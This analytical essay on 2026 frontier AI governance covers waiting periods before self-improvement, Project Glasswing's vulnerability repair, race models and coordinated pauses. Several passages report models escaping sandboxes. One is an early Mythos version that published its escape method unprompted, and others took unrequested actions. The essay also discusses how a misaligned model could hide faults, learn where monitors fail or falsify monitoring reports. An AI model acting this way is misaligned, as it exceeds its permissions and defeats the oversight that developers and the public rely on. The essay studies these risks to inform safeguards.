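Developers can also introduce a model gradually. OpenAI's long-horizon mathematical model, which was built to work on one problem for a long time, kept escaping its sandbox. OpenAI paused it and then restored internal access in stages. A developer could introduce a model to research on its successor the same way, starting with a few users and jobs that can't touch the training code. Each stage is useful only if staff examine the results before allowing the next one.

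### How much a waiting period slows the loop

On November 30, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety work is exempt. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei wants legal speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

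Staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, so research slows but doesn't stop. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days sets research back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of work with the new model. The wait also limits how many generations of models, each helping to build the next, can fit into a year.

| Wait | Cost if the new model makes research 10% faster | Cost if it makes research twice as fast | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
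|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 5.5 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 8.2 days | 45 days | 4 |

At the current pace of development, waiting two weeks before using a new model would delay Anthropic's work very little. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one to two months apart. A two-week wait would have ended before the next model was ready, while a 90-day wait would have left researchers using a model at least one generation old.

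A two-week wait would matter more if an AI system could build its successor in a day or two. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. It does, but a two-week wait still allows 26 rounds a year. If each round made research 10% faster, research would be almost 12 times as fast after 26 rounds (1.1²⁶), compared with about 1.8 times after six and 1.5 times after four. Two weeks is therefore a weak limit on the runaway process it is meant to prevent, and the longer waits in Amodei's proposal would slow that process much more.

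A developer could also get around a wait of any length by making small updates and calling the result the same model. The rule has to define how large a change starts a new wait, and whether the rule applies to unfinished versions that staff can use before training ends.

### What people can learn while they wait

A waiting period gives staff time to test the model for dangerous abilities, try to provoke misbehaviour and watch how it handles other internal work. It also lets them check whether they can stop the model and whether their monitors can interpret its reasoning.

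How much they learn depends on how much they use the model in that time. If they run 20,000 monitored tasks in two weeks, they have about a 98% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 5,000 tasks, but only about a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 200,000. Working at the same rate for 90 days would raise the second figure to about 47%. Running that many tasks in two weeks would help just as much, if the company had the computing power and enough people to review the results.

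Some problems take longer than two weeks to recognise. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents first got online through the package server 18 days after the first recorded attempt to misuse it, so two weeks of observation could have ended before anything alarming happened. Staff didn't understand the pattern until July.

A longer wait helps less if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. It also can't show how a fault in the model's work will affect a successor that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to look for such faults later, by testing the successor with tools the earlier model didn't build. The wait should end only when the tests give acceptable results. If capability work starts automatically on the fifteenth day, staff who find something worrying on the thirteenth will have to argue for a delay instead of continuing their investigation.

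### Starting with alignment research

The exemption for safety work lets alignment researchers use a new model before their colleagues in capability research. This fits Karnofsky's advice to use safe systems to align the next generation. The head start may also correct an imbalance, because a model given to both groups on the same day would probably help capability research more. The acceleration METR measured was on well-specified tasks, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. Much capability research is similar, since researchers can test whether a new training method improves scores. It is harder for alignment researchers to tell whether a model is honest or merely appears to be.

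Some alignment work can be specified just as clearly. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers (AI agents doing the work of human researchers) mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging, because developers know of many faults and have too few people to repair them. But somebody had already found these ten failures. The study is much weaker evidence that agents can discover failures nobody has thought of, or that their repairs will still work in a more capable successor.

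A serious objection to starting with alignment research is that a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage there. It might propose a fix that hides a fault, or learn how the monitors work and where they fail. Hobbhahn's plan depends on the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research not scheming successfully, and a developer two weeks into testing can't be sure of that. Alignment research should therefore be exempt from the wait but not from monitoring. The new model can start by studying known failures in isolated copies of older models, where people can repeat the experiments and an earlier, better understood model can look for flaws. It should write training data, grade its successor or design the monitors only after it has a good record on work that people can check.

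### Who decides what counts as safety work

Anthropic decides which projects its exemption covers, and many projects improve both safety and capability. Training a model not to cheat on programming tests makes it safer, but also makes it a better programmer. Tools for reading a model's internals can reveal hidden aims and also help engineers train the next model more efficiently. A researcher may sincerely call such a project safety work when its main effect is to speed up the successor's development.

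The developer could count a project as capability work if its results will enter the next model's training within the waiting period, unless a reviewer outside the team exempted it. The safety team could start other projects immediately but would keep the new model's code and findings from capability teams until the wait ended. This would delay some useful repairs, so the reviewer would need the authority to release urgent ones early.

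The company could also publish how much of a new model's computing time it used under the exemption. If 95% of the research in the first two weeks counted as safety work but only 20% did afterwards, outsiders would have good reason to ask what had changed. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, could check a sample of the exempt projects.

A team that mislabels its project gains at most two weeks under a 14-day wait, but up to three months under the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. The longer wait would therefore need much stricter checks on the exemption.

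## Can the system reduce the danger from other AI systems?

Anthropic's waiting period keeps a new model out of capability research, but staff can still use it for work that protects other people. In the second phase of Karnofsky's scenario, once a developer is confident that its powerful system is safe, the developer should do such work urgently, because less careful developers may soon have a similar system.

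He suggests several uses for a safe system:

- Defenders can repair software and strengthen other protections before attackers have equally good tools.
- Researchers can look for alignment methods cheap enough that rivals will adopt them.
- The developer can produce evidence of how dangerous such systems are.
- Governments, or companies that have agreed to check on each other, can detect dangerous projects.

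These uses reduce the danger only if the safe systems, together with the people and computing power behind them, are at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. Of these uses, repairing software has had the largest public trial so far.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, because attackers could exploit it. The company gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain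 critical software also got access, and that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The blog Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The partners got the model only in April, so they had about two of those four months to use it before general release.

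Anthropic has since released models of this class in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Since August, customers have also been able to get Mythos 5's findings from a scan of their code without using the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives defenders much of the benefit while making it harder to use the model to build attacks.

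### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

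Repair has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Outside security firms reproduce some of the possible flaws, judge their severity and write reports, while Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers. In both cases, the maintainers have to design the fixes. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from Openwall (2026), which carried the first numbers from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from a later edition of the dashboard, Anthropic (2026).

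| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. The number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Anthropic acknowledges that it probably misses some unannounced fixes, so the real backlog may be smaller. But a patch doesn't protect anyone until users install it, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they have.

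Some critics use a lower count of 217 repairs, which *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) attributes to a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares those repairs with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". This comparison is too harsh because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The count also includes only repairs marked in Anthropic's public ledger, which hides most details until a disclosure period ends. It is fairer to compare the 629 patches with the 5,087 reports, though the result is still disappointing.

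VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the reports are harder to dismiss. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. About 63% of the reported flaws went to maintainers without the firms checking them, in some cases at the maintainers' request. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports. They accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejected 19.

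VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may not have been useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time. Both explanations fit the count, so it neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's warnings.

### How OpenAI's programme differs

OpenAI has offered a special model to selected defenders since April. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber within hours of Anthropic opening a code scanner to its business customers. OpenAI later built the Daybreak tiers, and it released Astra to paying customers with the advanced cyber functions blocked. Anthropic at first withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public.

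Anthropic's approach gives attackers less to jailbreak, while OpenAI's lets more defenders take part, including individuals. The results are hard to compare because OpenAI's figures for Astra measure how often it completes defensive tasks in tests, while Anthropic's dashboard counts reports and repairs. A model can do very well on OpenAI's tests and still add to the backlog of reports awaiting repair on Anthropic's dashboard.

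### Repair against spread

Giving defenders a head start helps only if they repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

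Suppose defenders get the model on day 0 and take four weeks to find, check and report a flaw. The maintainer hears about it on day 28 and has a patch on day 42, and users have installed it by day 87. If open models lag by four months, one with similar abilities arrives on day 120, about a month after users have installed the patch.

If one volunteer receives seven reports at once, roughly the average number per project by November, and fixes one every two weeks, the last patch appears on day 126 and users have it by day 171. On day 120, users are protected against only the first three flaws. A seven-month lag would give attackers the open model around day 213, after users had installed all seven patches. The outcome depends as much on how long the maintainer takes to work through the reports as on the quality of the model.

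Open models may take longer to match Mythos Preview than their average lag of four months. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the model jumped well ahead of the previous trend. If it was six months ahead and open models kept to their old pace, they would need about ten months to match it.

But attackers may not have to wait for open weights. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Mozilla's result is some evidence that Mythos is better, though the two versions of Firefox may not have received the same amount of testing. If Schneier is right, attackers already had comparable tools, and holding the model back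 gave defenders little extra time.

A developer can help most by speeding up repair. In the three weeks after Anthropic opened its code scanner, businesses used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about 30 times the weekly rate in the open-source programme. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers. A developer should therefore send a tested patch with each report where it can, start with the most dangerous flaws, and pay people to review and install the fixes. Usage credits mostly pay for more scanning, while Anthropic's work with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with bug reports, more directly addresses the shortage of people to handle repairs.

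Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports of security flaws more slowly. Agreeing makes sense for minor flaws, but attackers can exploit a serious flaw whether or not the maintainer knows about it. For serious flaws, the developer should offer extra help instead of a delay.

### Methods, evidence and detection

Rivals are more likely to adopt an alignment method if it takes little extra time or effort. Suppose a method adds 20 days to a 100-day training run. A company that is two weeks ahead would lose its lead by using it. If AI researchers can reduce the delay to two days, the company can use the method and stay ahead. Karnofsky worries that even a 10% increase in effort would be too much for some developers. If each of five companies independently had a 90% chance of accepting the extra effort, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one refused.

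Developers already share some of this work. Anthropic has published research on reducing misalignment in models that act as agents, and on training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. But publishing a method doesn't ensure that rivals use it properly. A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to people with bad aims.

A convincing demonstration of danger also gives rivals a reason to slow down, while convincing evidence of safety would let a careful company move faster with less worry. A developer should describe the dangerous behaviour and the conditions that produced it, but withhold the training methods, which could help rivals build stronger systems.

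Detection is the least developed of Karnofsky's proposals. Two companies could agree to let an AI system read each other's training records and report only breaches of a shared rule, so that neither learned the other's secrets. Governments could use similar systems to look for secret projects, although stopping them would still require state power. The monitoring system would have access to very sensitive material, and if it were misaligned, it could hide breaches or invent them. The companies would need a way to check its reports without opening all their records, and nobody has yet shown publicly that such an arrangement works between leading developers.

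### If the system isn't safe

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the developer can be confident in its own system, but Mythos shows that this can be uncertain. During testing, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a sandbox. It got out and emailed the researcher, but then it also published its method on several obscure public websites without being asked, according to *How scary is Claude Mythos*. Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, later took most of the unrequested actions that AISI recorded in July.

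Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a safety assessment of Mythos Preview, on the day it announced the model. The assessment covers the model's training and abilities, including how well it can keep secrets. But Anthropic was judging its own model. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the company that the misalignment risk from the later Mythos 5.2 is low, although he disputes its judgement of how much that model speeds up AI research.

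A small error in such a judgement can reverse the case for deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that other developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a defensive system would reduce this to 8%. If the system itself adds an independent 1% risk, the total risk falls to about 8.9%. If it adds 3%, the total rises to about 10.8%. The break-even point is about 2.2%, and nobody can currently measure the risk from a new model that precisely.

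Some defensive work doesn't require much trust in the system. A security firm can reproduce a reported flaw, and a programmer can review a patch before anyone installs it. A flaw that the model deliberately leaves out of its report is harder to notice, but the developer can plant known flaws and have a different model scan the same code. These checks make software repair a sensible first use for a system whose safety is uncertain. They are much weaker for alignment research or for monitoring other companies, where people may not recognise a wrong answer.

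### Why biology is harder to defend than software

Once a software maintainer has written a patch, millions of machines can install it with little effort. Defenders can also study a program's source code and fix a flaw permanently. But old equipment may never receive the update, and Glasswing's backlog shows that volunteers can't always write a patch in time.

In biology, finding a weakness doesn't give people a way to fix it. A developer could give vaccine researchers a powerful model four months before anyone else, but companies would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine, and health workers would have to deliver it. In 2020, about eleven months passed between publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorised doses of a fully tested vaccine, which was exceptionally fast. The four-month head start would end long before a similar effort finished.

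Models already speed up parts of biological work. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants working with viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the trial is limited evidence about what attackers could do.

Some biological defences, such as better ventilation, stockpiled masks and screening of synthetic DNA orders, don't depend on knowing the pathogen. AI could help people design or plan these, but putting them in place takes years. In biology, a developer should therefore rely mainly on restricting dangerous abilities, and shouldn't assume that giving defenders early access will make later release safe.

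### An excuse to keep building

A company can use the need for defence to justify almost any new system, since a rival's stronger model always seems to require a stronger one in reply. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, seven months after presenting Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public. Hindustan Times compares the Mythos Preview announcement with OpenAI's 2019 warning about its text generator GPT-2. Amodei was OpenAI's research chief at the time, and the company released GPT-2 in stages later that year. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings have often come close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

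Glasswing gives little support to the claim that defenders need a stronger model as soon as possible. Anthropic says the limit on fixing flaws is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. A model that only finds more flaws would add to the backlog, and if it leaked or a rival matched it, attackers could search the same unpatched software.

Defenders of continued development can reply that a stronger model may also write better patches and catch flaws before programmers release their code. They can add that rivals will build such models anyway, so stopping would give up the defensive benefit without preventing the danger. A developer could test the first claim before training a stronger system for defence. It could give maintainers its current model for a fixed period, pay for the human work, and publish how many serious flaws remain unrepaired and why. If most are waiting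 for someone to review or install a fix, spending the money on that work would protect more people than spending it on another model.

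## What should the developer do when rivals do not slow down?

A company that doubts whether its next system is safe may still deploy it because a less careful rival would otherwise go first. The company is weighing the risk of deploying against the risk of holding back, and simple arithmetic shows how much this argument has to assume.

### If someone worse would go first

Suppose that if a company holds back, there is a 60% chance that a rival deploys a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.6 × 5% = 3%. If the company goes ahead, it adds a 2% risk of its own and lowers the chance that the rival deploys to 50%. The rival's share of the risk falls to 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%, but the total rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.975 ≈ 4.45%.

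Going ahead is more dangerous here, even though the company's system is less than half as risky as the rival's, because the release does little to stop the rival. Going ahead would be safer only if it cut the rival's chance of deploying to below about 20%. If the risk from the company's own system were above 3%, going ahead would be more dangerous even if it stopped the rival completely.

| Change to the example | Total risk if the company holds back | Total risk if it goes ahead |
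|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4.45% |
| The release cuts the rival's chance to 10% | 3% | 2.5% |
| The company's own risk is 0.5% | 3% | 2.99% |
| The rival's risk is 20% | 12% | 11.8% |
| The release makes the rival hurry, so its risk rises to 7% | 3% | 5.4% |

The last row matters because a release can make a rival less likely to deploy but also more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies in a race spend less time at each level of capability, so they have done less safety research by the time they reach the next one.

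Nobody can measure any of these inputs. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the two systems' risks, and rivals keep their plans secret. The effect of a release on a rival is especially hard to estimate, because the company will see what the rival does after only one of the two choices.

Self-interest biases all the guesses in the same direction. The company's staff know how hard they have worked on safety, but they see mostly the rival's products and public failures. Their salaries, shares and reputations also depend on going ahead. They can therefore easily underestimate their own risk and overestimate both the rival's risk and the effect of their release on the rival.

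The rival's staff can make the same mistakes. Suppose two companies each believe that their own system has a 2% risk and the other's has a 20% risk. By the figures in the table, both would go ahead. If each system really has a 5% risk, the combined risk is almost 10%.

A company that wants to use this argument should have people with no stake in the release estimate the inputs. It should also check whether going ahead would still be the better choice if its own system were twice as risky as it thinks. None of the three cases in the table that favour going ahead passes that test. For example, doubling the company's own risk from 0.5% to 1% raises the total to about 3.5%, compared with 3% for holding back.

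### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

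Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means ability matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it makes its AI less safe by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

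Now suppose that every team knows every other team's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its expected value is then also just below *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, the highest at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

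| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Only its own ability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *μn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1, otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's ability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* < *e*, otherwise the same plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |

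Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is 0% if the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everyone's ability is public. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

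Less enmity always lowers the risk. Halving it in this example cuts the second figure to 19% and the third to 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams at full enmity, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. But if ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win. When enmity and *μ* are both low, public information can be safer than private.

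The result about information applies to teams' abilities, so it gives no reason to hide safety methods, accidents or test results that reveal a danger. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy about abilities can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

The model leaves out much of the situation in 2026. It assumes one race with one winner, while real companies release competing models every few months and can learn from failures in between. It also assumes that all the teams feel the same enmity and know exactly how much danger each safety cut adds. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the model doesn't include the risk from several dangerous systems in use at once. The model is therefore useful for seeing which conditions make a race worse, but its percentages are not forecasts.

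*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) found that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. It concluded that both competition and each person's willingness to take risks shaped these choices. The choices of people in a simplified game are weak evidence about company boards. But if companies behave similarly, a careful developer with a long lead could push its rivals into taking more risks, which would weaken the case for keeping the careful company in front.

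### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys what all of them have.

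If each of the three companies chooses its own pace, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for them together, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. One company slowing down alone therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

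These figures are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the importance of the prize so that the companies would race as fast as he had assumed. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Racing is still much more dangerous than following the rule, but the difference is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

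The model also shows why the effect of a small slowdown is hard to predict. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

Even so, 27% of a large reduction is substantial. Gan's model doesn't support a company's claim that its restraint is pointless unless everyone joins. But his figure is for an extreme case in which the company almost stops its capability research for several years, which few companies could survive commercially.

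### Policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies already cover what happens if rivals are less careful. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

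This honestly describes the pressure a company faces, but the condition weakens the promise. Amodei estimates that a few months separate the leading US companies. If that doesn't count as a significant lead, the policy would almost never require a pause, and it would be least likely to require one when the race was closest and the danger from cutting corners was highest.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 stated that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted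 similar ones.

Such clauses make some sense for measures that work only if everyone uses them. If a rival has already published the weights of a model that can build cyberattacks, refusing to help with the same attacks protects few people. But a rival's carelessness about one danger doesn't justify relaxing safeguards against another. For example, a competitor's failure to protect its users doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape from its sandbox.

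The clauses can also lead developers to relax safeguards one after another. If company A relaxes a safeguard because of a small, reckless developer, company B can then cite A, a much larger and more respectable company, to justify doing the same. Each step looks minor, and nobody has to decide to abandon the safeguard altogether. OpenAI's condition that it would announce any change helps, because outsiders can then challenge its comparison with the rival. A stronger clause would require an outside assessor to confirm that the rival's system is as capable and that its safeguards are weaker, and it would expire once the rival fixed the problem.

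Developers who say they can't pause alone should also say whether they would want to pause if everyone else did. Mowshowitz asks Amodei this because Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead, but also says that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. A company that objects only to falling behind should welcome an agreement that covers its rivals. If it would still refuse, it has another objection that coordination wouldn't resolve.

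### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to change their rivals' behaviour by example. Anthropic would show that a careful practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers would then push other companies to copy it. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and he stresses that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

Amodei gives hiring as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is hardly impartial, and Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

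Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI quickly made the same promise. But matching a rival's promise is easier than carrying it out, and Mowshowitz says neither company has fully provided the employee-like access it offered.

This method probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to see, such as publishing a risk report. Recruits can reward a company for adopting those. But slowing down is expensive, and rivals benefit if they don't do the same.

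Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This implies that Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even its own safety practices remain far from adequate.

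### Deals, mergers and joint pauses

Agreements between companies can make the race less dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually lowers the risk because there are fewer competitors. Gan gets a similar result, with the chance of catastrophe at 53% for two companies, 75% for three and 81% for four.

OpenAI's 2018 charter made a promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. By November 2026 the company described a different aim, and its *People must remain in control of the future* favours a market in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner. Such a market would reduce the harm a company suffers from losing, which the race model calls enmity, but it would leave more companies able to cause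 a catastrophe. A merger has the opposite drawback of giving more power to one company and its owners.

Companies could also reduce the incentive to race by committing to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to this kind of commitment. A company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it. This works only if each company believes the winner would keep its promise after becoming extremely rich and powerful.

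A joint pause addresses speed directly. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed the following sequence:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety conditions.

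Under this scheme, a company that reports a danger doesn't fall behind its rivals, so caution is less of a disadvantage. But the scheme also gives companies a reason to hide failed tests, since reporting one would stop everyone's work and make the company unpopular. It therefore needs an outside tester. It also needs a way to detect cheating, because a company that secretly continues while the others stop gains a lead. For similar reasons, a laboratory report summarised by Fudan University makes a joint pause conditional on effective verification, and calls for leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

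Antitrust law is another obstacle. It exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance assesses qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. A safety agreement could pass that test, but companies can't be certain in advance that it will.

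Companies could reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on tests and safeguards, never on prices, customers or release dates. An independent tester could tell each participant whether a model had passed without revealing how it worked. The companies could also ask the competition authorities for an opinion on the pause. They would have to ask before any model fails a test, because a legal review could take months.

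In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls and outside audits and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop models. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies use part of the extra safety to race faster. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the chance to about 4%.

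### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

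The letter did not commit its signatories' employers to anything. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. Others objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. That objection is fair to the executives who signed, since they could slow their own companies, but less fair to ordinary employees, who can't halt a training run on their own and took some professional risk by signing.

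Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12 and proposed embedded evaluators in every company, joint efforts by industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of AI, and international coordination with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

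OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month, after one of them escaped from its sandbox. The company says this had "a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Each company may therefore underestimate how careful the others are, which would make the argument about a worse rival seem convincing.

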